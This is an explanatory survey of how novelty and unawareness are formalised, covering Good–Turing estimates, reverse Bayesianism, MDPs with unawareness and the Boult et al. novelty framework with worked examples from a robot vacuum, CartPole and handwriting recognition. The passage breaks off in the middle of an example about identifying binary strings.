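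*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 57 people did a similar task in an environment more like the noisy television. It had three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and a side branch of 50 pictures that followed each other at random. An algorithm that seeks information eventually stops exploring such a branch because it has nothing more to learn there, while algorithms that seek novelty or surprise keep returning. Participants who had found only the smallest prize kept exploring the branch round after round, and some people explored it even after finding the largest. Novelty-seeking again fitted the choices best. But participants could choose when to move on, so the task was more like switching between channels than watching static.

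### How exploring agents keep their records

Designers of artificial agents use similar scores to reward exploration, and they have to decide which past events to include in the score. In *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025) use a program that selects training levels, such as mazes or racetracks, for a learning agent. They fit a probability distribution $p$ to the agent's past pairs of states and actions. The novelty of a new level is the average of $-\log p$ over the pairs the agent produces in it. The program combines this score with an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance on the level.

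The record has a fixed length, so new pairs replace the oldest ones. A maze the agent mastered long ago can therefore count as novel again. Teoh and colleagues chose this design partly because learning agents tend to forget old skills.

Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, take the opposite view and require that a visited state never count as novel again, because otherwise an agent could collect rewards by cycling through a few states. Their agent explores web applications, and a step earns a reward of 1 if it makes the application run code that no earlier step in the session has run. Returning to the start page does not reset the record of which code has run. In ten applications not used in training, the agent averaged 20.7 rewards in 50 steps. Two agents built on the larger commercial model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with access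 to their full history, averaged 19.9 and 20.9.

This score avoids the problem of television noise, since a page that displays random patterns keeps running the same code. But it would also miss a change that matters, such as a shop's website doubling its prices, because the same code would display the new prices.

### The chance of meeting an unseen kind

Most of these scores assume that the system can already represent whatever occurs. Barto and colleagues also object to defining novelty as low probability on these grounds, because a system can assign a probability only to an observation it can represent. They accept that a camera might be able to represent every observation by listing all possible pixel patterns. That list would include a photograph of a dragon fruit, but the supermarket scale would still have no category for the fruit.

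Economists and philosophers use the term unawareness for never having considered a possibility. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A shopkeeper who has heard of dragon fruit but does not know whether her supplier sells it lacks information, while one who has never heard of it is unaware of it. The unaware shopkeeper may still realise that there are fruits she has never heard of, and she can ask how likely the next item is to be one.

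The statistician I. J. Good published an answer in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose the shopkeeper has weighed 100 items of 20 kinds, and 8 of those kinds occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next item is of an unseen kind is

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen once}}{\text{items seen}} = \frac{8}{100} = 0.08$$

This is because 8 of the 100 items were the only ones of their kind, and only those 8 would have been new if they had come last. If the items come independently from an unchanging distribution, each was equally likely to come last, so the last item would be new about 8% of the time.

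The estimate requires no list of unseen kinds, but it can be unreliable in small samples. For example, it would be zero if every kind the shopkeeper had seen had occurred at least twice, even though she couldn't be sure that she had seen every kind.

Sandy Zabell treated the problem as one of rational belief in his 1992 paper "Predicting the unpredictable". A Bayesian learner normally starts with a list of possible kinds. Zabell's learner instead gives probabilities to patterns of repetition, such as "the first two items are alike and the third is different", which it can describe without naming any kind. His main assumption, partition exchangeability, is that two patterns are equally probable if they divide the items into groups of the same sizes. For example, the pattern above must be as probable as "the first item is different and the last two are alike".

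Zabell used this approach to justify a rule that Augustus De Morgan had proposed in 1838, by which the probability of a new kind after $T$ items is $1/(T+1)$. After 100 items it is about 0.01, however many kinds have turned up. Schipper discusses a more flexible rule, due to Pitman and Zabell, with two parameters $\alpha$ and $\theta$. If $k$ kinds have occurred so far, and kind $j$ has occurred $n_j$ times, then

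$$P(\text{new kind}) = \frac{\alpha k + \theta}{T + \theta}, \qquad P(\text{kind } j) = \frac{n_j - \alpha}{T + \theta}$$

A higher $\theta$ makes new kinds more probable from the start, and a higher $\alpha$ makes each kind already seen add more to the probability of another new one. De Morgan's rule has $\alpha = 0$ and $\theta = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\theta = 2$, the shopkeeper's 20 kinds in 100 items give a probability of 8/102, or about 0.08, that the next item is a new kind. If 30 of the 100 items were potatoes, the probability that the next is a potato is 29.7/102, or about 0.29.

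Schipper shows which patterns of choice between bets would reveal that a person has such beliefs, and how to calculate $\alpha$ and $\theta$ from those choices. The parameters then describe the person's attitude to novelty, and they may not suit the shop. Partition exchangeability also treats the order of events as irrelevant. If the last five items were all of new kinds, the shopkeeper might reasonably suspect a new supplier, but the rule would give the same probability as if those five items had been spread over the whole day.

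### None of the above

Counting works for items that come in a long series. It is less help to the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner who finds its wheels spinning and half the room uncleaned. She considers a flat battery and a blocked brush, but has never thought of wax on the floor. A cautious Bayesian would add a third hypothesis, that the cause is something else. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis, and Abner Shimony recommended in 1970 that scientists reserve some probability for it.

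Suppose she gives the battery a probability of 0.6, the brush 0.3 and the catch-all $C$ the remaining 0.1. The evidence $E$, the spinning wheels, has a probability of 0.01 if the battery is flat and 0.02 if the brush is blocked. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{0.1 \times P(E \mid C)}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times P(E \mid C)}$$

She cannot calculate $P(E \mid C)$, the likelihood of the catch-all, because it should be an average over all the explanations she has not thought of, weighted by their probabilities. For example, waxed floors make spinning wheels likely and a closed door does not, but she has thought of neither explanation. The catch-all's probability after the evidence depends heavily on this likelihood. It would be 45% if the likelihood were 0.1 and 89% if it were 1.

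The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested comparing only the hypotheses that somebody has formulated. The battery and the brush are now equally probable, since 0.6 × 0.01 equals 0.3 × 0.02, whatever the likelihood of the catch-all. But to decide whether a new battery is worth buying, the owner needs the actual probability that the battery is at fault, because both hypotheses may still be very unlikely.

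### Making room for a new possibility

Suppose instead that the owner had considered only the battery and the brush, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, when a neighbour asked whether she had waxed the floor. Bayes' theorem does not tell her how to revise her beliefs, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses that already have some. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as

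$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)}$$

for any events $E$ and $F$ that the person could already describe, where $\pi_0$ are her probabilities before she becomes aware of the new possibility and $\pi_1$ those afterwards.

If she gives the wax a probability of 0.2, the old hypotheses share the other 0.8 in their old proportions. The battery gets 0.48 and the brush 0.32, so the battery is still one and a half times as probable as the brush. The process is "reverse" because ordinary Bayesian updating would undo it if she later ruled out the wax, returning her probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule does not determine what probability she should give the wax.

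The rule of Pitman and Zabell gives such a number for repeated sampling, and Schipper shows that it obeys reverse Bayesianism. When an item of a new kind appears, the denominator $T + \theta$ in each known kind's probability grows by the same amount, so the ratios between those probabilities stay the same. Partition exchangeability alone does not guarantee that these ratios are preserved.

A common objection is that learning of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose the neighbour mentions a software fault that drains batteries overnight, which the owner had never thought of. This gives her a new reason to suspect the battery, so she should not keep the old ratio between the probabilities she gave to the battery and the brush. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that reverse Bayesianism fails as a general rule for reasons of this kind.

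*Unforeseen Evidence* accepts that becoming aware often provides information, and generalises the rule by adding a step of ordinary updating. The owner first makes room for the new possibility without changing the old ratios, and then updates on what she has learned. If she notices the wax tin beside a charger whose light shows a full battery, she first moves to 0.48 for the battery, 0.32 for the brush and 0.2 for the wax. She then rules out the battery, which leaves 0.62 for the brush and 0.38 for the wax. This reply saves the rule but weakens it, because unless we can say independently what the person learned, we can explain almost any change in the ratios as the effect of some evidence.

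Another objection is that people may reveal possibilities for their own benefit. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal, such as an insurer, who offers contracts without knowing what types of customer exist. If a customer tells the insurer about a new type, she should not simply add it to her beliefs when no customer of that type would have spoken up. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types that the insurer cannot rule out after learning of the new type. It argues that this hardly restricts the rule, which never applied to events with zero probability.

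Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed open-minded Bayesianism in 2016, which includes a catch-all in the list of hypotheses from the start. They represent the catch-all's probabilities by sets of possible assignments rather than single numbers. When somebody formulates a new theory, it takes its probability from the catch-all, leaving a smaller catch-all.

To simplify, suppose the owner begins with single probabilities of 0.48 for the battery, 0.32 for the brush and 0.2 for anything else. When she hears of the wax, she might give it 0.15 and leave 0.05 for everything she still hasn't thought of. The probabilities of the battery and the brush stay the same, whereas under reverse Bayesianism they had to fall because she had treated these two as the only possibilities. The ratio of battery to brush is 3 to 2 under both approaches, so the objection about the battery-draining fault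 applies to both.

Open-minded Bayesianism also allows old evidence to support a new theory. Once the owner has thought of wax, she can ask how likely wax would make the wheel-spin she saw yesterday. Before she thought of wax, the wheel-spin could not count for or against it. The catch-all hypothesis still has no definite likelihood, so sets of probabilities represent her ignorance but don't remove it.

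### Actions that nobody has thought of

An agent can also be unaware of something it could do. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process to cover this. Its definition includes both the full sets of states and actions and the ones the agent is aware of at the start. The agent can perform only actions it is aware of, but one of these is a special "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. For example, a robot designed to walk on level floors might discover a way to step over loose rocks.

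The definition includes a discovery probability $D(j, t)$, the chance that the next attempt to explore reveals a new action, given that $j$ actions remain undiscovered and the last $t - 1$ attempts found nothing. It can rise with $t$, as when someone looks for the power button on a new phone and has fewer places left to check after each failed attempt. In a search for a mathematical proof it may fall, because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists.

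The main result is that this probability determines whether an agent can learn to act almost as well as if it had known every action. If the probability is too low, no algorithm can guarantee this. If it is somewhat higher, learning is possible but may take exponential time, and if it is high enough, polynomial time is sufficient.

Examples with one undiscovered action show why. The chance of not finding it in $n$ attempts is the product of the chances of failing at each one.

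| Chance of success at attempt $t$ | Chance of no discovery after $n$ attempts | Attempts needed to make failure unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | falls towards 1/2 | no number is enough |
| $1/((t+1)\ln(t+1))$ | falls roughly like $1/\ln n$ | exponentially many |
| $1/(t+1)$ | $1/(n+1)$ | 19 for a 5% chance of failure |

In the first case, the agent has an even chance of never finding the action, however long it explores. Halpern and colleagues prove that such limits apply even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it would bring. Similarly, a mathematician may know that a proof would be very valuable and still never find it. When learning is possible, their algorithm URMAX learns without being given the number of states or actions. It adapts an earlier algorithm, RMAX, which assumes that every action it has not tried often enough brings the highest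 possible reward, and this leads it to try them all.

The algorithm must know the discovery probability, which Halpern and colleagues interpret as the agent's own estimate. Making that estimate is a problem much like that of the catch-all, because the agent has to say how easily it would find something it cannot describe. An agent exploring a phone with a limited surface can count the places left to check. A robot on unfamiliar rocks has no such list. It could use its record of past discoveries, as Good and Turing did, but only if new actions turn up in roughly the same way as the old ones did. An agent that does not suspect it is missing anything has no reason to explore. Halpern and colleagues set that case aside because such an agent can only choose among the actions it knows.

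## How does the 2021 unifying framework define novelty?

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, defines novelty separately for the world, the agent's observations and the agent's internal state. It does so because an agent that is unaware of some possibility may register nothing new even when someone who knows the whole environment can see that it has changed.

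Their framework lists what a researcher must specify, such as the task and the possible world states. Each complete set of choices is one theory of novelty, so any task has infinitely many theories. All of them are implicit, meaning they include functions for testing whether a state is novel but need no procedure for producing novel states. Similarly, a reader can check whether a point is on a circle with the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ without knowing how to draw the circle. Boult and colleagues argue that any theory that generates novelties, for example by transforming environments, must be incomplete.

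### The elements of a theory

The table lists the elements for a task $\mathcal{T}$ and how much of each an agent can use.

| Element | What it contains or does | Available to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| World space $\mathcal{W}$ | The allowed world states, each a list of $d'$ numbers | No |
| Observation space $\mathcal{O}$ | The possible observations, each a list of $d$ numbers, with $d \le d'$ | Yes |
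| Agent state space $\mathcal{S}$ | The agent's possible internal states | Yes |
| Perceptual operator $P$ | Turns a world state into an observation | Only its output |
| State recognition function $f_t$ | Takes an observation and the previous internal state, and gives a new internal state and an action | Yes |
| Experience tensor $E_t$ | The world states up to time $t$ | No |
| World dissimilarity $D_w$, threshold $\delta_w$ | Measures how different two world states are for the task | No |
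| Observation dissimilarity $D_o$, threshold $\delta_o$ | Does the same for what an agent would observe in them | Only an approximation |
| World regret $R_w$ | Scores an action, given the world state | No |
| Observation regret $R_o$ and agent regret $R_f$ | Score an action, given the observation | Only an approximation |

The world space can cover only part of the world. For the robot vacuum cleaner, it could be a house or only the floor of one room. A researcher can also restrict it to a finite list of objects and relationships.

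The perceptual operator includes any processing that happens outside the agent. If a separate program turns the robot's camera images into a map of obstacles, that program is part of the operator, and the map is the observation. Boult and colleagues store the operator's settings in the world state, so a hardware fault changes the world state.

Both dissimilarity functions take two world states and give a number of zero or more. The observation version first passes the states through the perceptual operator. Two different states can have a dissimilarity of zero if the difference doesn't matter for the task. Boult and colleagues avoid the word "distance" because people's judgements of similarity do not follow the mathematical rules for distances, such as the rule that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.

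The thresholds depend on the task and on what users need. AlShami and colleagues point out that the framework relies on the dissimilarity function to separate known from novel. In football, for example, a shot at goal and a pass are both kicks, but they serve different purposes. The framework doesn't settle whether a program that has seen only passes should treat a shot as novel.

Regret is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best available action. World regret and observation regret can differ because they use different information. Suppose the robot drives normally over the waxed floor and misses half the room, but would have missed only a tenth by driving gently. Its world regret is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If nothing it observes reveals the wax, the best agent with the same observations would also have driven normally, so its observation regret is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Agent regret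 can be higher than observation regret if the agent performs worse than the best agent could with the same observations.

Boult and colleagues use the term "oracle" for an evaluator with access to the true state of the world. Only an oracle can compute world regret or establish that a world state is truly novel. The agent also lacks the true observation dissimilarity function, because it is trying to learn that function from data or relies on a programmer's approximation. It can also estimate some regret where there should be none, since the best decision on limited information sometimes turns out badly.

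In practice, evaluators rarely have an oracle's knowledge. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022), in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, apply the framework to programs that recognise activities in videos. They note that nobody truly knows the world dissimilarity and world regret for this task, and that researchers approximate them using a dataset's labels. A wrong label therefore makes the evaluator's measure of novelty wrong too.

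### Three conditions for novelty

A world state $\check{w}$ is a **world novelty** at time $t$ if

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_w(w, \check{w}; E_{t-1}) > \delta_w$$

This means that even the most similar state in the record differs from $\check{w}$ by more than the threshold. The record has to stop at $t-1$ because it would otherwise include the current state, whose dissimilarity to itself is zero.

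For example, suppose we describe the robot's world by two numbers from 0 to 100, one for the grip of the floor and one for the brightness of the room. The record contains the states (80, 50), (75, 60) and (82, 40). We measure dissimilarity by adding the difference in grip to the difference in brightness, and set the threshold at 15. Waxing the floor produces the state (30, 50). Its dissimilarities to the recorded states are 50, 55 and 62. The smallest, 50, exceeds the threshold, so the wax is a world novelty.

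An **observation novelty** has to meet the same condition with the observation dissimilarity and its threshold:

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_o(w, \check{w}; E_{t-1}) > \delta_o$$

If the robot's camera measures only brightness, the waxed room gives an observation of 50, the same as the first recorded state. The smallest dissimilarity is therefore zero, and the wax is not an observation novelty. If a new lamp raises the brightness to 85, the nearest recorded brightness is 60. The difference of 25 exceeds the same threshold of 15, so the lamp is an observation novelty.

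An observation $x$ is an **agent novelty** if the state recognition function cannot match it to any internal state, or puts the agent in a special state that it reserves for novel inputs. With $\mathcal{N}$ for the set of such special states, the second case is

$$f_t(x) \in \mathcal{N}$$

where $f_t(x)$ stands for the new internal state. Suppose the robot's program reports something new whenever the brightness is below 10 or above 90. A lamp that raises it to 95 then causes an agent novelty, but the lamp that raises it to 85 does not, although both are observation novelties.

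Misclassifying an input does not make it an agent novelty. The supermarket scale gave the dragon fruit a 46% probability of being an apple. If the scale rejects everything below 60%, the dragon fruit is an agent novelty. Without such a rule, the scale prints a label for apples, and the fruit is not an agent novelty. The set $\mathcal{N}$ is empty for an ordinary classifier that cannot reject inputs.

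Under the conditions for world and observation novelty, a gradual change may never count as novel. If the floor lost 10 points of grip each week, every new state would be within 10 points of the previous one, so none would exceed the threshold of 15, even after the grip had fallen from 80 to 30. A researcher could avoid this by defining dissimilarity over longer stretches of experience, which the framework permits. Boult and colleagues mention comparing consecutive states and comparing whole distributions as ways to detect changes that single observations do not reveal.

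The same scene can also become an observation novelty after the agent has seen it many times, if the perceptual operator changes. The paper's example is a transmission glitch that corrupts the image of a familiar, static scene.

### Combining the types

A state can be novel in any combination of these three ways, or in none. Boult and colleagues name several of these combinations and use regret to define two more subtypes.

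| Subtype | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty together | The robot sees an unfamiliar rug and reports it |
| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | Wax that leaves the camera images unchanged |
| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | The phantom obstacle in the corridor |
| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | The robot treats the unfamiliar rug as an ordinary floor |
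| Managed | World novelty with an agent regret below a small limit $\varepsilon$ | The walls are a new colour, and the robot cleans as well as before |
| Nuisance | Novelty with a significant difference between world regret and observation regret | Wax that the robot could handle by driving gently if it knew about it |

The subtypes overlap. If the robot never reports the wax, the wax is imperceptible, ignored and a nuisance all at once. Boult and colleagues give a chart of 32 cases that combines the three types of novelty with high or low world regret and high or low observation regret. The chart is not fully consistent with the written definitions, because it labels some faux novelties "managed" although a managed novelty requires a world novelty by definition.

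We can now answer the paper's three opening questions. A noticeable change that does not affect performance can be novel, in which case it is called a managed novelty. A harmful change that the agent cannot perceive is an imperceptible novelty. A sensor error in an unchanged world is a faux novelty.

These answers depend on the dissimilarity functions. If the world dissimilarity excludes wall colour, the new paint is not a world novelty. The phantom obstacle is harder to classify, because the world state includes the settings of the perceptual operator. If the world dissimilarity weights those settings heavily, the electrical fault in the camera counts as a world novelty and the phantom is no longer a faux novelty.

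Prijatelj and colleagues use "nuisance" in a second sense, for new features that are irrelevant to the task, such as a dancer's shirt in a colour the program has never seen. They cite the original definition, but their usage does not match it. Under the original definition, the wax is a nuisance because the two regrets disagree, even though it is highly relevant to cleaning. The new paint is irrelevant to cleaning but does not meet that definition, because both regrets are zero.

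Features irrelevant to a task can still reduce a program's accuracy. Prijatelj and colleagues tested two activity-recognition programs on videos altered in six ways not used in training, such as rotation and inverted colours. Both programs became less accurate, even though the activities stayed the same. Rotation and inverted colours reduced accuracy the most, while blurring hardly affected the better program.

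Boult and colleagues advise test designers to avoid managed and nuisance novelties or to allow for them in the scoring. Otherwise, a tester might penalise the robot for cleaning a waxed floor badly when it could not detect the wax.

### CartPole's world and its observations

Boult and colleagues apply the framework to CartPole, the pole-balancing simulation, with the following variables and default values.

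| Variable | Default value |
|---|---|
| Gravity, $G$ | 9.8 |
| Mass of the cart, $M_c$ | 1.0 |
| Mass of the pole per unit of length, $M_p$ | 0.1 |
| Length of the pole, $L$ | 1.0 |
| Force of a push, $F_p$ | 10.0 |
| Other horizontal force on the cart, $F_h$ | 0 |
| Limits of the cart's position | −2.4 and 2.4 |
| Limits of the pole's angle | −12° and 12° |
| Time between updates, $\tau$ | 0.02 seconds |
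| Starting time | 0 |
| Starting position, velocity, angle and angular velocity | Each random between −0.05 and 0.05 |

The agent observes only the current values of the four quantities in the last row and has to keep the cart and the pole within their limits.

If we treat two world states as points and measure their dissimilarity by the ordinary distance between them, the result depends on the choice of units. Making the pole half a metre longer would add 0.5 to the difference in that variable if we measured lengths in metres, but 50 if we used centimetres. The distance also doesn't reflect how much each variable affects the motion, and it would be positive for two runs that differ only in the pole's starting angle, although nothing about the world has changed.

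Boult and colleagues instead compare how two worlds develop from the same observed position. Their observation dissimilarity between a first world $w$ and a second world $\check{w}$ is

$$D_o(w, \check{w}) = \mathbb{E}_{\check{x}_0, t}\left\| P\big(T(M(w, \check{x}_t), a_t^*)\big) - P\big(T(M(\check{w}, \check{x}_t), a_t^*)\big) \right\|_2$$

The calculation has four steps.

1. Take an agent that acts optimally in the first world and run it in the second. At each time $t$, record its observation $\check{x}_t$ and its action $a_t^*$.
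2. Set both worlds to that observation. The function $M$ does this by replacing the four observed values and leaving hidden ones, such as gravity, as they are.
3. Apply the same action in both worlds, using the transition function $T$, and measure the distance between the next two observations.
4. Average these distances over time and over different starting positions.

The result is the agent's average error when it uses the first world's physics to predict the next observation in the second world. The world dissimilarity uses the same calculation without the perceptual operator. If the two worlds have the same hidden values, every prediction is correct, so the dissimilarity is zero wherever the cart and pole start.

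Under the standard equations of motion, the size of the prediction error depends strongly on which variable changes. Suppose the cart is at rest and the pole is upright. If the force of a push is 20 instead of 10, the next observation after a single push is 0.35 away from the prediction. Doubling gravity produces no error at that moment, because gravity does not tip a perfectly upright pole. If the pole leans by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, doubling gravity produces an error of only 0.016.

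The formula reduces the dependence on units but doesn't remove it. The error from the stronger push is 0.35 with angles in radians, but would be about 17 with angles in degrees.

The dissimilarity is asymmetric because the agent is optimal in the first world, but the observations come from its run in the second. Exchanging the worlds changes both the agent and the positions at which we compare predictions. For example, one agent might keep the pole nearly upright while the other lets it lean. The same difference in gravity would then have a larger effect on the predictions of the agent that lets the pole lean.

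The measure also requires an optimal agent, which is available in CartPole but not in most real problems. Boult and colleagues allow an evaluator to use another reference agent, but note that the dissimilarity then depends on the choice of agent.

### Which changes affect the agent?

For their simulations, Boult and colleagues built a near-optimal agent that looks one step ahead. It predicts the result of each push and chooses the one that brings a weighted sum of the observed values closer to zero. The weights are 1 for the pole's angle, 0.005 for its angular velocity, and zero for the cart's position and velocity. The agent is non-adaptive, so its predictions keep using the original values of gravity, force and length after the world changes.

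In this domain, the loss at each step is 1 if the cart or pole passes its limit at the next step, and 0 otherwise. With $\ell$ for the loss and $a_t^*$ now for the best action given the same observation, the observation regret is

$$R_o(x_t, a_t) = \ell(x_t, a_t) - \ell(x_t, a_t^*)$$

World regret is the same here because no hidden moving object interacts with the cart or pole. The two could differ if, for example, an invisible pendulum hung above the pole and sometimes hit it.

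The simulations changed the force of a push and the other horizontal force, and averaged the dissimilarity over 20 starting states. In both cases, dissimilarity increased with the gap between the true value and the value the agent assumed, but the two changes affected performance very differently.

Moderate changes to gravity, the length of the pole or the force of a push hardly affected the agent's performance. Boult and colleagues found this surprising, since the agent was planning with the wrong physics. The agent probably tolerated these errors because it only has to choose between two pushes. A wrong value for gravity shifts the predictions for both pushes in much the same way, so it usually doesn't change which one is better. Performance collapsed only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counteract gravity or so strong that it immediately tipped the pole past its limit.

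A horizontal force unknown to the agent, such as a steady wind, reduced performance much more. Such a force directly affects which way the agent should push. If the wind pushes the cart to the right, for example, the agent should probably push left. The agent did worse as the gap between the true force and the assumed one grew. Once the horizontal force exceeds 10, the force of the agent's own push, the pole will fall even if the agent knows about the wind and acts optimally.

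Boult and colleagues use regret to separate these cases. They test an agent that is optimal in the original world and measure its regret in the changed one. If the regret is positive, the agent could improve by learning about the change. If it is zero, they conclude that the change does not affect performance and the agent can ignore it.

That conclusion does not follow when the wind is too strong. When neither push can keep the pole within its limit, both actions have a loss of 1, so the regret is 1 − 1 = 0 even though the agent is about to fail. Low regret can therefore mean either that a novelty is harmless or that no agent could have done better. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to look at the loss as well as the regret.

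A moderate change to the force of a push is both a world novelty and an observation novelty. It counts as managed because the agent's regret stays low. The novelty is unanimous if the agent also reports the change and ignored if it does not.

Whether a change is perceptible depends on the dissimilarity function as well as on the sensors. Changing the force of a push produces an observation novelty even though force is not among the four observed values, because the function depends on how observations change from one step to the next. For the vacuum cleaner, the wax would be imperceptible if we compared camera images one at a time. But if the robot also recorded its position and we compared where it ended up with where it should have ended up, the slipping wheels would make the wax an observation novelty.

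Boult and colleagues illustrate imperceptible novelty in CartPole by imagining a second, unobserved cart and pole that never influence the first. Lengthening the hidden pole changes the world but none of the agent's observations. The novelty is managed as long as the agent's only task is to balance the visible pole. If the agent also had to report changes to the hidden pole, the novelty would become a nuisance, because world regret would depend on detecting those changes but observation regret would not.

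### Novelty in handwriting

Members of SAIL-ON's working group on novelty, including those who developed the framework, applied it to more domains in a 2024 book edited by Boult and Scheirer. The book has chapters on CartPole in two and three dimensions, image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly. Each chapter defines dissimilarity and regret for its domain, gives examples of the types of novelty, and tests predictions from the resulting theory.

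In *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021) had already extended the framework's theory for image classification to handwriting. The world consists of handwritten pages, and the perceptual operator is a camera or scanner, possibly followed by a program that extracts features. An agent can have three tasks: transcribing the text, identifying the writer, and recognising the page's overall appearance, such as a clean scan or an antique background.

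The same handwritten page can be novel for one task and familiar for another. If an unknown person copies a familiar sentence, the page is a world novelty for identifying the writer but not for transcription. If a known writer uses an unfamiliar symbol, the page is a world novelty for transcription.

For writer identification and appearance, the evaluator can calculate regret from the table that compares correct labels with the agent's answers. For transcription, one measure is the character error rate, the share of characters the agent gets wrong. If the agent makes two mistakes in a line of 40 characters, the rate is 2/40, or 5%. Since a perfect transcription would have an error rate of zero, the agent's regret is also 5%.

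Prijatelj and colleagues give examples of several subtypes:

- The microscopic composition of the paper can be an imperceptible novelty, because a camera does not record it but a human examiner can determine it by other means.
- Noise in the camera can cause a faux novelty.
- A new language written in familiar characters is a managed novelty if it hardly affects the transcription.
- A stain that the agent keeps mistaking for a character is a nuisance novelty.

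Applying the framework to handwriting changes some of its definitions. Boult and colleagues measure observation regret against an oracle or the best agent with the same observations. Prijatelj and colleagues define it by the agent's own measure of importance, such as the loss function that a neural network minimises in training. A network can minimise that function and still transcribe badly, so the two definitions can give different results for the same page. Prijatelj and colleagues also treat agent novelty as equivalent to perceptual novelty, because they define the agent's state as the label it predicts. This makes it harder to distinguish a new observation from the agent's recognition that it is new.

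To test a first agent, Prijatelj and colleagues combined an English collection of handwriting with a French one. Unknown characters included scratched-out text and accented vowels. The agent transcribed 95% of characters and 87% of words correctly, and it correctly judged whether a line contained an unknown character 97% of the time. However, its training had included characters from the French collection as known unknowns, so the 97% does not measure how well it would detect kinds of characters missing from those examples.

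A larger evaluation consisted of about 55,000 tests on modified versions of the English collection. Each test began with familiar material and later introduced unknown writers, new pens or new backgrounds. The agent identified the writer correctly 73% of the time without novelty and 22% with it. The 22% figure combines changes that call for different responses. The agent should answer "unknown" for an unknown writer but still name a known writer who uses a new pen.

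## Can novelty be defined with one space and one test?

The 2021 framework defines novelty separately for the world, observations and the agent's internal state. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) reduces these three definitions to one general component and one test. Under this test, something is novel if everything already known can be ruled out. Prijatelj and Scheirer had also worked on the 2021 framework.

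### One component, used as often as needed

A component has three parts:

1. A state space $(\mathcal{S}, \Sigma)$, which is a set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible states together with a collection $\Sigma$ of the subsets that we can measure.
2. A dissimilarity function $D$, which gives a number of zero or more for how different two states are.
3. A history $s_1, \dots, s_t$ of the states recorded so far.

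Functions then link as many components as the problem needs. For the robot vacuum cleaner, one component could describe the house, a second the camera's readings, and a third the robot's internal states. The function from the house to the readings serves as the perceptual operator, and another function maps the robot's actions to changes in the house. We could also add a component for a tester with a friction meter, who would find the waxed floor novel even when the robot did not.

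Prijatelj and colleagues call the component "necessary and sufficient by definition" for measuring novelty, as long as the space and the dissimilarity function capture the novelty of interest. The researcher has to choose a space and a function that meet this condition. For example, if the house component has no number for grip, the wax cannot be novel in it.

The paper's notation for dissimilarity also has a flaw. It describes $D$ as comparing two states but writes it as $D: \Sigma \to [0, \infty)$, a function of one set. The paper calls $D$ a measure, which in mathematics is a function that gives the size of a set. If two sets do not overlap, the size of their union must equal the sum of their sizes. Suppose we read $D(\{a, b\})$ as the dissimilarity between states $a$ and $b$. Then

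$$D(\{a, b\}) = D(\{a\}) + D(\{b\}) = 0 + 0$$

because each term on the right compares a state with itself. Every pair of states would have a dissimilarity of zero.

The obvious fix is to let $D$ take two states, as in the 2021 framework. The paper's later definitions do this, so the error doesn't affect its theorems. But a dissimilarity function of two states is not a measure, so the link between the 2021 framework and measure theory is weaker than the paper claims. Researchers can still assign a probability to each set in $\Sigma$ and treat states as random, because probability is a measure.

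### Known or unknown

The test itself is an indicator function, which returns 1 for a known event and 0 for an unknown one:

$$\mathbf{1}(X_t, x) = 1 \ \text{ when } x \in X_t, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $x$ is the event and $X_t$ is the set of events known at time $t$, which depends on past observations and any built-in knowledge. The function gives novelty for the robot if $X_t$ is the robot's own set, or for an evaluator if $X_t$ is the evaluator's record.

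A threshold on dissimilarity fits this scheme. In the earlier example with grip and brightness, the known set is every state within 15 of a recorded one. The waxed floor is outside this set, so it gets a 0 until it is recorded and a 1 afterward.

A classifier needs a way to express that an input is unknown. The scale's probabilities for apple, pear and potato add up to one, so we can draw them as a point in a triangle with a corner for each class, called a probability simplex. Prijatelj and colleagues add a symbol "?" for unknown observations, which turns the triangle into a tetrahedron. The original triangle becomes the face where "?" has probability zero.

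An ordinary classifier can only place the dragon fruit on that face, while a classifier with the extra symbol can place it near the new corner. The diagram does not determine how near, so the extra symbol raises the same problem as the catch-all hypothesis. The paper's theorems avoid this problem by ruling out known hypotheses instead of assigning a probability to the unknown.

### Ruling out the known strings

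Prijatelj and colleagues define identification as either verifying that an observed item equals a member of the known set or falsifying its equality with every member. Until one of these happens, the item's status is undetermined. An item is a novelty if its equality with every known member has been falsified.

Suppose the known set contains the binary strings 000, 011 and 101, and the observed string, called the query, is 110. The algorithm reads the query from left to right.

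| Digits read | Known strings ruled out | Known strings left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 and 011 | 101 |
| 11 | 101 | none |

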